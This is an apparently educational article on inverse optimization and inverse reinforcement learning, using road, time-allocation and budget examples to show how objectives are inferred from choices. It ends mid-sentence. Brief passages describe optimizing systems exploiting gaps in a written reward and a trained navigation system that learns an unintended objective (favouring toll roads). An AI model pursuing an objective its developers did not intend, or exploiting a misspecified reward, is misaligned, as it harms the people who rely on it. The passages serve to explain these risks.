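# Lessons from Inverse Optimization for Learning the Objectives of AI Systems from Their Behaviour

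## The problem of inferring an objective from choices

Inverse optimization is a branch of applied mathematics that infers objectives from decisions. Ordinary optimization starts with an objective and a set of options and computes the best option. Inverse optimization starts with an option that somebody chose and computes the objectives under which it would have been the best, or close to the best. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a review of the field, lists uses in transport, power systems and medicine. For example, analysts estimate drivers' preferences from their routes, or doctors' treatment goals from the treatments they choose.

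AI researchers call the same problem value learning. It includes inferring what people value, so that an AI system can serve them, and inferring what an AI system is pursuing. Both tasks start from behaviour and use the same mathematics.

### One driver, three roads

Suppose a driver goes to work every morning and can take any of three roads.

| Road | Minutes | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | €6 |
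| Ring road | 40 | €2 |
| Country road | 60 | none |

The driver's problem, picking a road, is called the forward problem. The three roads are its feasible set, the options open to the agent (whoever or whatever decides). Minutes and tolls are features, which are measurable properties of an option that may matter to the agent. Two objective weights, θ₁ for a minute and θ₂ for a euro, express how much each feature counts, so a road costs the driver θ₁ × minutes + θ₂ × euros. Anyone who knows the weights can solve the forward problem by adding up each road's cost and picking the lowest. If a minute is worth 20 cents to the driver, the motorway costs €12, the ring road €10 and the country road €12, so the driver takes the ring road.

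In the inverse problem the observer knows the table, sees the driver take the ring road, and wants the weights. The ring road has to cost no more than the motorway, which is ten minutes faster and €4 dearer, so a minute is worth at most 40 cents. It also has to cost no more than the country road, which is twenty minutes slower and €2 cheaper, so a minute is worth at least 10 cents. The driver therefore values time at somewhere between €6 and €24 an hour. All the weights that satisfy both conditions make up the inverse-feasible set. In general notation, if X is the feasible set, φ(x) lists the features of option x, and x̂ is the option the agent took, the inverse-feasible set contains every θ for which

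θ·φ(x̂) ≤ θ·φ(x) for all x in X.

The calculation needs an assumption about how objectives turn into behaviour, in this case that the driver always picks the cheapest road. Such an assumption is called a behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate (2023) stress in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that nobody can infer an objective from behaviour without one. The observer has also assumed that only time and tolls matter, so the calculation would assign a value of time even to a driver who takes the ring road for the view.

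### Linear programs, convex functions and Markov decision processes

How hard the inverse problem is depends largely on the kind of forward problem behind it, and three kinds recur.

Suppose the driver splits twenty trips a month among the three roads and can spend at most €60 on tolls. The total cost is now a weighted sum of the numbers of trips on each road. So are the quantities that the limits restrict, which are the total number of trips, the number on each road (which can't be negative) and the amount spent on tolls. An optimization problem whose objective and limits all have this form is called a linear program. Its feasible set has flat sides and corners. The cost changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so when the set is bounded, as it is here, at least one corner is always among the best points.

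Other costs do not change at a constant rate. At motorway speeds, fuel use climbs increasingly steeply with speed, while each extra kilometre per hour saves less time than the one before. Both curves are convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, so a driver who chooses a speed by weighing time against fuel is minimizing a convex function. If a speed is better than all nearby speeds, it is the best overall, which is why computers handle convex problems well. Linear programs are the simplest convex problems.

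Then there are decisions that come in sequences. A driver who picks a turn at every junction, in traffic that changes partly by chance, faces a Markov decision process. It consists of states (where the car is, how heavy the traffic is), actions (the turns), and probabilities for the next state given the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later: with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The agent's decision here is a whole policy, a rule that fixes what to do in every state, possibly with some randomness. The forward problem is to find the policy with the largest expected value of

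r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where s and a stand for the state and action at each step. Some authors minimize costs instead, which changes only the sign.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a good policy from experience. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from a policy or a record of behaviour. Features and weights play the same roles here. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat an expert driver as maximizing a weighted sum of known features, where θ again denotes the unknown weights.

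### Learning what people want, and what a machine is after

The first reason to learn human values from behaviour is that they are hard to write down. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, give the example of driving. A car should arrive quickly, safely and cheaply, but somebody has to decide how much speed is worth how much risk. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of deciding exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. People make these trade-offs every day without being able to state them as numbers. A developer also has little room for error, because a system that optimizes hard will exploit whatever the written reward left out. Skalse and Abate argue that for tasks such as making a robot arm grasp objects safely or making a language model always be polite, it is extremely hard to write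 a reward that no unintended behaviour can maximize.

Knowing the reward that developers chose is not enough to tell what an AI system is pursuing, because no step of training installs the reward as the system's own objective. Training adjusts the system's numerical parameters until its behaviour scores well on the training cases. Suppose a navigation system is trained in a region where the toll roads are always the fastest. It scores equally well there whether it has come to favour fast routes or toll roads, so the developers cannot tell from the reward which it favours. The difference shows up only when the system meets a slow toll road, perhaps after thousands of people have come to rely on it. The objective of a large language model is even harder to determine from its training, since developers train it in several stages with different targets, and no single formula covers the result.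 An observer who wants to know what such a system will do in new conditions has to study the system itself, and its choices are the most accessible evidence.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) suggests using the method to learn a skill from an expert or to find out what reward a "natural system" is optimizing. Biologists have since applied inverse reinforcement learning to animals. The same calculation works on an artificial system, with the practical advantage that a developer can test copies of a program in thousands of chosen situations, while someone observing people mostly has to rely on the choices they happen to face.

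### Earthquakes, tolls and rewards

Geophysicists were the first to study inverse problems, because they cannot directly measure much of what they want to know. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, brought the idea into optimization with two examples. The first is seismic tomography. A network represents a region of rock divided into cells, and the cost of each link is the time a seismic wave takes to pass from one cell to the next. Waves from an earthquake reach the recording stations by the quickest paths, and geologists use the arrival times to infer the link costs. The second example is road planning. Planners have figures for the cost of each stretch of road in time, distance or money, but drivers often perceive a different cost, and the routes they take are evidence of it.

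Burton and Toint's method changes the planners' initial costs as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes, until the observed routes are the shortest. In a small example from their paper, a route that should be shortest initially costs 31, while a rival between the same two points costs 13. The routes share one link, and each has three links of its own. If these were the only two routes to compare, the smallest change that closes the gap of 18 would lower the cost of each of the observed route's own links by 3 and raise each of the rival's by 3, so that both routes cost 22. The number of rival routes can be exponential in a large network, so the algorithm adds a constraint only when the current costs violate it. Many sets of costs would make the observed routes shortest, and the method reaches a unique answer by choosing the set closest to the initial costs.

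In *Inverse Optimization*, Ahuja and Orlin (2001) credit Burton and Toint with starting optimizers' interest in such problems, and extend the approach to linear programs in general. They prove that the inverse of a linear program is also a linear program if one measures the change in costs by the sum of absolute changes or by the largest single change. In one of their applications, a planner knows which traffic pattern would be best for everybody and looks for the smallest tolls that would make selfish drivers produce it. If several sets of tolls would work, the planner can choose any of them. Chan and colleagues call this a design problem and distinguish it from estimation, where the objective is a fact about the agent and the observer can get it wrong. Value learning is an estimation problem, and the early methods did not have to deal with its full difficulty.

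IRL came out of machine learning. Russell (1998) proposed the problem informally in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and two years later Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms. Two of these require knowing the agent's entire policy, while a third needs only a finite record of its behaviour.

The two literatures then diverged. Chan and colleagues describe "limited cross-pollination" between them, with later IRL drawing more on statistical methods such as maximum likelihood than on optimization theory. Economists also developed their own methods. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) found that methods developed independently in economics and machine learning belong to a common class of optimization problems. Junca and Leiva still consider the link between inverse optimization and IRL relatively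 underexplored, but there are signs that the two fields are reconnecting. In *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Dong (2026) simply classifies IRL under inverse optimization.

### Existence, uniqueness, stability

In the early twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a mathematical problem as well-posed if a solution exists, the solution is unique, and it changes little when the data change little. He developed these conditions while studying the equations of physics, but they work equally well for testing methods of recovering objectives.

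The inverse problem does not have a unique solution. If both of the driver's weights are zero, every road scores zero, so the ring road is optimal, but so are the other two. An agent with this objective is indifferent to everything, so any behaviour is optimal for it. Similarly, Chan and colleagues point out that if every reward in a Markov decision process is zero, every policy is optimal. A computer that searches for weights consistent with the observations may therefore return all zeros, which correctly solves the inverse problem as stated but contains no information about the agent.

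If the driver cares about money at all, we can fix the weight on a euro at 1. This rules out all-zero weights and removes the harmless ambiguity between a set of weights and its double. But the driver's value of time could still be anywhere from €6 to €24 an hour. Watching the driver take the ring road on a thousand more mornings, with the same three roads and the same tolls, would not narrow that range. This is a question of identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data of a given kind would single out the objective.

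Whether an observer needs the true objective depends on what they want to do with it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learns to perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. An observer who only wants to copy behaviour in familiar surroundings may therefore not need the true weights. In new surroundings, the wrong weights can lead to bad choices. Suppose a bridge opens that saves twenty minutes over the ring road for an extra €5. A driver who values time at €10 an hour should stay off it, and one who values time at €20 an hour should take it. An assistant that confuses the two costs either driver about €1.67 a trip. This loss, measured by the driver's true objective, is called regret. Use in new conditions is a large part of the reason for learning an objective at all. Ng and Russell call the reward function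 the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Whether the inverse problem has a solution can also depend on whether both weights may be zero. Suppose the driver chooses a fourth road, which takes 45 minutes and costs €3. The ring road is both faster and cheaper, so if neither weight can be negative, the fourth road is optimal only when both are zero. Likewise, if the driver takes the motorway on Monday and the country road on Tuesday, only zero weights make both choices optimal. Allowing both weights to be zero guarantees a solution, but it may be worthless. If the observer excludes that case, a single unusual choice can leave the inverse problem with no solution.

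Small errors in the data can also greatly change the inferred objective. Suppose two roads differ by one minute and 20 cents. A driver who pays for the faster one values a minute at 20 cents or more. If the true difference in time is only 12 seconds, the same choice implies at least €1 a minute, so an error of 48 seconds in a half-hour trip changes the bound by a factor of five. Chan and colleagues report a related problem with fitting a single linear program to many noisy decisions. Under some common methods, the best-fitting weight vector is always perpendicular to one side of the feasible set, and a slight change in the data can turn it by 90 degrees, making it perpendicular to another side.

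## Inverse linear programming

An observer who sees a driver take one of three roads has two conditions to check, one for each road not taken. A linear program usually has infinitely many feasible points, so the conditions cannot be listed one by one. Duality theory assigns a value to each constraint the agent faces and replaces all these conditions with a short list of linear equations, which is why the inverse of a linear program is another linear program.

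### Four hours and two goals

Suppose an agent has four hours to divide between two goals and can spend at most three hours on either. If x₁ and x₂ are the hours it spends on each, its feasible set, option set A, is

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4.

The agent maximizes θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, whereas the driver minimized a cost. For now, we assume that the weights sum to 1 and write w for the weight on goal 1, so the weight on goal 2 is 1 − w. The observer sees the agent spend three hours on goal 1 and one hour on goal 2, the choice (3,1), and wants to know w.

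On a graph, option set A is a square with its top right corner cut off, with corners at (0,0), (3,0), (3,1), (1,3) and (0,3). At least one corner is always among the best points, so the observer only has to compare the agent's choice, (3,1), with the other four corners. The agent's choice is worth 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w to it. The corner (1,3) is worth 3 − 2w, so w must be at least 0.5. The corner (3,0), which means spending three hours on goal 1 and none on goal 2, is worth 3w, so w can be at most 1. The other two corners don't narrow this range, so the inverse-feasible set runs from w = 0.5 to w = 1.

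Comparing corners is easy here because there are only five. With thirty goals, each limited separately to between zero and three hours, there would be more than a billion corners.

### Prices on the agent's limits

Suppose w is 0.7. The observer can then prove that (3,1) is the best choice without looking at any other. Multiply the limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 by 0.3, multiply x₁ ≤ 3 by 0.4, and add the results:

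0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ ≤ 2.4.

The left side is the agent's objective, so no option in A is worth more than 2.4, and (3,1) is worth exactly that. The two multipliers measure how much the agent would gain if each constraint were relaxed by an hour. A fifth hour in total would be worth 0.3 to the agent, and permission to spend a fourth hour on goal 1 would be worth 0.4.

In general notation, the agent maximizes θ·x subject to the limits aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, numbered from i = 1 to m. (A lower bound such as x₁ ≥ 0 fits this form as −x₁ ≤ 0.) Each limit gets a price λᵢ, and the priced limits have to add up to the objective:

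Σ λᵢaᵢ = θ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

This condition is dual feasibility. Whenever it holds, every feasible x satisfies θ·x = Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·x) ≤ Σ λᵢbᵢ, so Σ λᵢbᵢ is a ceiling on what the agent can achieve. The strong duality theorem adds that if x̂ is optimal, some set of prices brings the ceiling down to exactly the value of x̂:

θ·x̂ = Σ λᵢbᵢ.

Conversely, a feasible decision that reaches the ceiling must be optimal.

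Substituting Σ λᵢaᵢ for θ turns the last equation into Σ λᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x̂) = 0. Each bracket is the slack in a limit, the amount the agent leaves unused. Neither prices nor slacks can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Any limit with slack therefore has a price of zero. The agent would gain nothing from more of something it has not used up. This condition is called complementary slackness, and *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (Buchheim and Duer, 2025) traces it to the mathematician George Dantzig in the late 1940s.

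In the forward problem the decision and the prices are both unknown, and complementary slackness multiplies one by the other, so the conditions are not linear. In the inverse problem the observer already knows x̂ and can see which limits have slack. Those limits drop out. If B is the set of binding limits, the ones that x̂ uses up completely, the whole inverse-feasible set is given by

θ = Σ λᵢaᵢ over the limits i in B, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

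The unknowns are now θ and the dual variables, and the conditions are linear in both. There is one equation per weight, however many options the agent had. At (3,1), the binding limits are the four-hour total and the cap on goal 1, so θ₁ is the sum of their dual variables and θ₂ is the dual variable of the total alone. Dual variables can't be negative, so θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ 0, which again puts w between 0.5 and 1.

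The products can be replaced with linear equations only if the observer sees the whole decision. An observer who knows only how long the agent spent on goal 1 does not know which limits have slack, so the products remain. Buchheim and Duer study a general version in which the unknown parameters can also shift the limits. They show that even deciding whether any parameters fit a partly observed decision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every instance.

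Instead of checking each limit, an observer can require only that the ceiling equal the value of x̂. Chan and colleagues point out that this strong-duality form is equivalent to complementary slackness when the fit has to be exact, but that the two forms suggest different ways of measuring error when it does not. The equivalence also requires x̂ to be feasible. Suppose a faulty timer records the agent's choice as (3.1, 1), which breaks two limits. Some slacks are now negative and can cancel positive ones. With a weight of 10 on goal 1 and −1 on goal 2, the ceiling equals the value of the recorded choice, even though the agent could not have made that choice. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2019), in *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of Fit*, prove that if the feasible set is bounded, the strong-duality form has a non-zero solution for every point outside it. The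 observer therefore needs to check separately that the recorded decision was possible.

### The cone at a corner

The same equations can be drawn with arrows. Each limit has a normal, an arrow that points out of the feasible set at right angles to the side where the limit binds. The normal of x₁ ≤ 3 is (1,0), which points right, and the normal of x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 is (1,1), which points diagonally up and right. The objective θ is also an arrow, and the agent moves as far in its direction as the limits allow. The agent can't improve on a corner if θ lies between the normals of the sides that meet there, because any move that improves the objective would cross one of those sides.

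The sums of non-negative multiples of the normals form a cone, which in two dimensions is a wedge with its tip at zero. Gupta and Zhang (2020), in *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, prove that the objectives that explain an observed decision are exactly those in the cone of the binding limits' normals (with the signs reversed, because their agent minimizes). If the observer has several decisions, θ must lie in all their cones, and the overlap is also a cone.

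For option set A the wedges are as follows.

| Choice | θ lies between | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | (1,0) and (1,1) | 0.5 to 1 |
| (1,3) | (1,1) and (0,1) | 0 to 0.5 |
| (3,0) | (0,−1) and (1,0) | 1 or more |
| (0,3) | (0,1) and (−1,0) | 0 or less |
| (0,0) | (−1,0) and (0,−1) | none |

The five wedges cover every direction and overlap only along their edges. All agents with w strictly between 0.5 and 1 therefore make the same choice, whether they barely prefer goal 1 or care about almost nothing else. In a linear problem, a corner choice reveals a range of weights but not where in that range the agent's weights fall.

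### The nearest objective to a prior guess

Ahuja and Orlin choose from the range by starting with a prior guess θ⁰ and changing it as little as possible. Their measure of change contains absolute values, which are not linear, but a standard trick removes them. Each weight gets an upward change αⱼ and a downward change βⱼ, both non-negative, and the inverse problem becomes

minimize Σ (αⱼ + βⱼ)

subject to θⱼ = θ⁰ⱼ + αⱼ − βⱼ for every weight j,

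θ = Σ λᵢaᵢ over the binding limits, and every αⱼ, βⱼ, λᵢ ≥ 0.

An optimal solution never both raises and lowers the same weight, since cancelling the overlap would reduce the total. The sum therefore equals the total absolute change, and the objective and constraints are all linear. Zhang and Liu had already obtained a linear program for this measure in 1996. Ahuja and Orlin extended it so that the observer can penalize changes to some weights more than changes to others. To minimize the largest change instead, they add one more variable, require that no change exceed it, and minimize that variable.

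If the forward problem is to find the shortest route through a network and all changes count equally, they show that the inverse needs only one ordinary shortest-route calculation. The answer lowers the costs of some links on the observed route and leaves all other costs unchanged. In Burton and Toint's example, minimizing the squared changes instead spreads the gap of 18 evenly over both routes. Taking all 18 off the observed route gives the same sum of absolute changes, so that measure can leave several answers tied.

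Suppose that before seeing the agent choose (3,1), the observer guessed w = 0.3. The guess lies outside the range from 0.5 to 1, so the method moves it to the nearest value in the range, w = 0.5. An hour on either goal is then worth the same, so every point on the edge from (1,3) to (3,1) is tied for best, including the one the agent chose. Such ties occur whenever the observed decision is not optimal under the guess. The nearest objective that makes the decision optimal lies on the boundary of the cone, and a boundary objective always ties the observed decision with others.

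Ties matter if someone uses the estimate to act. An assistant that works for the agent using w = 0.5 could spend one hour on goal 1 and three on goal 2, since that division ties for best under the estimate. If the agent's true w is 0.9, that division is worth 1.2 to the agent, compared with 2.8 for the agent's own choice, so the regret is 1.6.

Buchheim and Duer distinguish two versions of the inverse problem. In the optimistic version, the observed decision has to be one of the optimal decisions, and in the pessimistic version it has to be the only one. The names come from problems with a leader and a follower, such as a planner who sets tolls and has to consider which route drivers will take when two cost the same. Most work on inverse optimization uses the optimistic version. The pessimistic version can also be tested with prices, since the observed decision is the unique optimum exactly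 when every binding limit can have a price above zero. At (3,1) the prices are 2w − 1 for the cap on goal 1 and 1 − w for the total, so w has to lie strictly between 0.5 and 1.

No objective is then nearest to the guess of 0.3, because for every w above 0.5 there is another that is closer. The observer has to require a margin, say w ≥ 0.55, and the data do not determine how wide it should be. Other methods avoid the boundary by choosing a point near the centre of the cone.

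### Choices away from the corners

Suppose instead that the agent chooses (2,2). The only binding limit is the total, so the cone shrinks to the single direction (1,1) and w must be exactly 0.5. This is more precise than the range from 0.5 to 1, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the objective is linear. Under that assumption, an agent with w = 0.51 would choose (3,1), so only an agent that is indifferent between the two goals could split its hours evenly. An agent that gets less out of each further hour on the same goal could choose (2,2) while caring more about one of the goals, but a linear objective cannot represent that.

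If the agent chooses (2, 1.5), it leaves half an hour unused and no limit binds. Every shadow price is then zero, so θ = (0,0). Geometrically, an agent inside the feasible set can move a little in any direction, so it would have moved if it valued any of them. Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, note that zero is the only solution for any interior decision when the feasible set has full dimension, as A does. A prior guess does not help. Given the guess (0.3, 0.7) and the choice (2, 1.5), Ahuja and Orlin's linear program returns (0,0), at a distance of 1 from the guess, and a solver would report this as the optimum.

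Small recording errors can produce all of these cases. Suppose the agent really chose (3,1), but the observer's record is off by six minutes.

| Recorded choice | Error | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | none | w from 0.5 to 1 |
| (2.9, 1.1) | six minutes credited to the wrong goal | w = 0.5 |
| (3, 0.9) | six minutes on goal 2 missed | w = 1 |
| (2.9, 1) | six minutes on goal 1 missed | zero objective only |

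The correct record gives a range of possible objectives, while the wrong ones give a single objective or none. Exact inverse linear programming is therefore safest when the observer knows the decision exactly, as with a planner's target. When the behaviour is measured, a narrow range of objectives may be a sign of measurement error.

### Scale and the zero objective

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's choices, but it can change the distance from a prior guess. Bulut and Ralphs call this property nonintuitive. For example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 5) both describe an agent that values the goals equally. If distance is the sum of absolute changes, the first is 0.4 away from a prior guess of (0.3, 0.7) and the second is 9 away.

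The guess can become useless if it is on a different scale from the estimated weights. Suppose the observer writes the guess as (3, 7), which expresses the same preferences as (0.3, 0.7), but still requires the estimated weights to sum to 1. After the choice (3, 1), the total absolute change is (3 − w) + (6 + w) = 9 for every w from 0.5 to 1, so the guess no longer gives any reason to prefer one of these values over another.

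A normalization fixes the scale, for example by setting the driver's weight on a euro to 1, and excludes the zero objective. The choice of normalization affects which agents the method can describe. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 excludes an agent that dislikes both goals, so the table of wedges has no value of w for (0,0), even though weights of −1 and −1 explain that choice. If the observer knows that no weight is negative, the sum-to-1 rule is harmless and the problem stays linear.

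Chan, Lee and Terekhov instead require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which allows any combination of signs. Gupta and Zhang point out that a rule of this type makes the problem nonconvex. With two weights, the allowed points form the outline of a diamond, and a straight line between two of them can pass through the interior, where points are not allowed. The observer could solve one linear program for each combination of signs, but twenty weights would require about a million. If the rule instead sets the largest absolute weight to 1, the observer needs only two linear programs per weight, one with that weight fixed at 1 and one with it fixed at −1. In both, the other weights stay between −1 and 1.

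With the zero objective excluded, no objective makes an interior decision such as (2, 1.5) optimal, and the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. Chan, Lee and Terekhov object that this happens even when the decision is extremely close to the boundary and an obvious objective would make it almost optimal. Methods for noisy decisions therefore look for the objective that fits best. Still, a report of infeasibility is more useful than a vector of zeros, because the observer learns from it that something in the model or the data is wrong.

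Gupta and Zhang exclude the zero objective while fitting the data but allow it when looking for the objective nearest to the prior guess, measured by squared distance. If zero is the nearest, the guess was very bad. Suppose the observer guessed that the agent dislikes goal 1 twice as much as it likes goal 2, with weights (−1, 0.5), and then saw it choose (3,1). Every nonzero objective in the wedge for (3,1) is at least 90 degrees from the guess, so the nearest point is the tip of the wedge at zero.

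A normalization does not exclude every empty explanation. Suppose the agent must use all four hours, so that x₁ + x₂ = 4. Weights of ½ each sum to 1, but they give every possible division the same value. Bulut and Ralphs describe the general case, in which the feasible set has no extent in some direction. An objective that points in that direction gives every option the same value, so it explains any decision, as the zero objective does. The observer can find such directions in advance from the equations that every option must satisfy, and treat any weight along them as unknown.

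### Whole numbers and yes-or-no choices

Many decisions involve whole units, such as how many scanners a hospital buys. A linear program in which some or all variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed integer program. Its feasible set can consist of separate points, and there is generally no short list of prices that proves one of them is best. Chan and colleagues describe a substitute for these prices that Schaefer developed in 2009, a function that assigns a value to every whole-number combination of the agent's resources. With ten resources at levels from 0 to 9, the function has ten billion unknown values.

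The alternative is to apply the definition directly and compare the observed decision with every other option. If the agent in option set A can work only in whole hours, it has thirteen options, so there are twelve comparisons. With twenty goals and four possible levels for each, there are more than a trillion options. It is enough to compare the decision with the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the options, but the number of corners can also grow exponentially.

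Wang (2009), in *Cutting plane algorithms for the inverse mixed integer linear programming problem*, adds comparisons between the observed decision and its alternatives only as they become necessary, as Burton and Toint did for routes. The algorithm starts from the prior guess and solves the forward problem with it. If the solution is better than the observed decision under that objective, the algorithm adds the condition that the observed decision must be at least as good as that solution. It then finds the objective closest to the prior guess that satisfies all the conditions so far, and solves the forward problem again. It stops when no option is better than the observed decision.

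In an example from Bulut and Ralphs, the agent chose (0,3) and the prior guess for the weights is (2, −1), with distance measured by the largest change in any single weight. Under the guess, the best option is (3,0), so the algorithm adds the condition θ₁ ≤ θ₂ and moves to (0.5, 0.5). Under these weights, (3,1) is worth 2 and the observed choice only 1.5, so the algorithm adds the condition 3θ₁ ≤ 2θ₂ and moves to (0.4, 0.6). The observed choice is now tied for best, again, with (3,1) at 1.8, and the algorithm stops after two conditions.

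Each round requires solving the forward problem, which can be slow for integer programs. Bodur, Chan and Zhu (2020), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, reduce this work by using the fact that a condition depends only on the direction from the observed decision to the rival. The options (2,2) and (1,3) lie in the same direction from (3,1), so both imply w ≥ 0.5. The nearby option (2,2), together with (3,0), determines the whole range of w, and the other ten comparisons are redundant. Their algorithm therefore looks for rivals close to the observed decision first and widens the search when it finds none. It solved the largest and hardest instances in the literature at the time. Elhedhli and Okur (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization: An Interior Point Perspective*, have since solved instances that it could not, although they still use Wang's type of algorithm to guarantee that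 the observed decision is optimal.

Bodur and colleagues also note that when all the variables are yes-or-no choices, any feasible decision is optimal for some linear objective. One such objective gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent accepted and −1 to everything it rejected. An objective built this way would perfectly fit even the decisions of an agent that tossed coins. An exact fit to a single set of yes-or-no decisions is therefore no evidence that the agent is pursuing anything, unless the observer restricted the possible objectives beforehand or can test the estimate on other choices.

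Confirming that an objective fits can also be hard, because the observer has to check that no option is better than the one the agent chose. A single better option is enough to show that the objective does not fit. Bulut and Ralphs prove that deciding whether any objective within a given distance of the prior guess fits is coNP-complete. This means that a "no" answer has a short proof, but no short proof is known for "yes" answers in general. In practice the observer has to be able to solve the agent's forward problem, which may not be possible if the agent is an AI system that plans better than the observer. If the observer's search misses an option that the agent considered, the algorithm lacks the condition it would have supplied and may stop at an objective under which the agent would have chosen differently.

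## Inverse convex optimization

In a linear forward problem, an observer can get a unique prediction or unique weights, but not both. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) shows that a uniquely best decision is always a corner of the feasible set, and many different weights are consistent with a corner. A choice such as (2,2) is consistent with only one set of weights, but other choices are equally good under those weights.

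Curvature removes this trade-off. If each further hour on a goal is worth less than the one before, the agent can have a single best decision on an edge or inside the feasible set. Its marginal gains have to balance there, which gives information about the weights.

Suppose the agent with four hours gets θ₁ ln x₁ + θ₂ ln x₂ from its work, where ln is the natural logarithm, and each hour takes one unit of effort. It spends x₁ = 2 hours on goal 1 and x₂ = 1.5 hours on goal 2, and leaves half an hour unused. With a linear objective, only zero weights could explain this choice. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so extra time adds θ₁/2 per hour on goal 1 and θ₂/1.5 per hour on goal 2. The agent stops where each of these rates equals the one unit of effort an hour takes, so the weights are exactly 2 and 1.5.

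The answer is also more stable. If the observer records 2.1 hours on goal 1 instead of 2, the inferred weight rises from 2 to 2.1. With linear objectives, the same six-minute error could reduce a range of possible objectives to one or none. Errors can still make the answer jump if they make a binding limit look slack or a slack limit look binding.

### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which bear the names of three mathematicians, extend this balancing to any number of limits. Suppose the agent maximizes u(x) subject to limits gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. The functions gᵢ are convex and u is concave, which means that −u is convex. The gradient ∇u(x) lists the marginal gains, one for each part of the decision. As in a linear program, each limit has a shadow price λᵢ. A decision x̂ is optimal if some set of shadow prices satisfies four conditions:

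1. The decision is feasible: gᵢ(x̂) ≤ 0 for every i.
2. No shadow price is negative: λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.
3. Marginal gains equal marginal costs (stationarity): ∇u(x̂) = Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x̂).
4. A limit with slack has a shadow price of zero (complementary slackness): λᵢgᵢ(x̂) = 0 for every i.

Every optimal decision also satisfies these conditions under a mild regularity assumption, for example that some option is strictly within every limit. If u and the limits are linear, the third condition becomes θ = Σ λᵢaᵢ, the equation for the cone at a corner.

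In the inverse problem, the observer knows x̂ and can therefore compute all the gradients in advance. If u is a weighted sum of known functions, u(x) = Σ θⱼφⱼ(x), the conditions are linear in the weights and the shadow prices, even if the functions φⱼ are nonlinear. Chan and colleagues credit Iyengar and Kang with using this linearity in 2005 for a broad class of convex problems. If the limits are also unknown, the conditions contain products of unknowns, and the inverse problem becomes much harder.

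Curvature does not always make the weights unique. Suppose the agent's hours cost it no effort, its weights are w and 1 − w, and it chooses (3,1). Both the cap on goal 1 and the four-hour total bind. The shadow price of the total must be 1 − w, and that of the cap must be w/3 − (1 − w). Neither can be negative, so w lies between 0.75 and 1, compared with 0.5 to 1 under the linear objective. Stationarity provides one equation for each part of the decision, but each binding limit adds an unknown shadow price. At a corner there are as many shadow prices as equations, so no equation is left to determine the weights.

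### Logarithms or square roots

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 to spend on two goods that each cost 1, and it buys 8 units of the first and 2 of the second. The budget is the only limit that binds, so the last unit of each good must be worth the same to the agent. If its utility is w ln x₁ + (1 − w) ln x₂, then w/8 = (1 − w)/2, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If its utility is w√x₁ + (1 − w)√x₂, the same condition becomes w/√8 = (1 − w)/√2, and the weights are 0.667 and 0.333.

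Each answer is unique and fits the choice perfectly. The table adds two more assumptions and shows what each fitted objective predicts if the price of the first good rises to 2.

| Assumed value of x units | Weights inferred from (8,2) | Predicted choice after the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 and 0.5 | (0, 10) |
| √x | 0.667 and 0.333 | (3.33, 3.33) |
| ln x | 0.8 and 0.2 | (4, 2) |
| −1/x | 0.941 and 0.059 | (4.25, 1.5) |

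The observer could get any weight on the first good from 0.5 to just under 1 by varying the assumed curvature. The choice of (8,2) provides one equation, which determines the weight if the curvature is already known but can't determine both. The answer is therefore unique only because the observer assumed a curvature. A solver would return 0.8 without reporting this ambiguity.

More data can help, but only if they come from situations where the objectives predict different choices. With a budget of 20 and the original prices, all three curved objectives predict (16,4), so only an observation after the price rise would distinguish them. An assistant that wrongly assumed logarithms when shopping for an agent with square roots would buy (4,2) after the price rise, leaving the agent as badly off as if it had lost 2.3% of its budget. If the first good's price rose to 4 instead, the equivalent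 loss would be 10%.

Other differences between objectives never affect choices. At any prices and with any budget, an agent that maximizes 0.8 ln x₁ + 0.2 ln x₂ buys the same goods as one that maximizes x₁^0.8 × x₂^0.2, because the second formula is an increasing function of the first. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* that an observer can at best learn which decisions are optimal in each situation.

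### Minimizing violations of the conditions

With many observations, usually no weights satisfy the KKT conditions exactly for all of them. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, look for the weights that violate the conditions least. For each observed decision k, they define two residuals:

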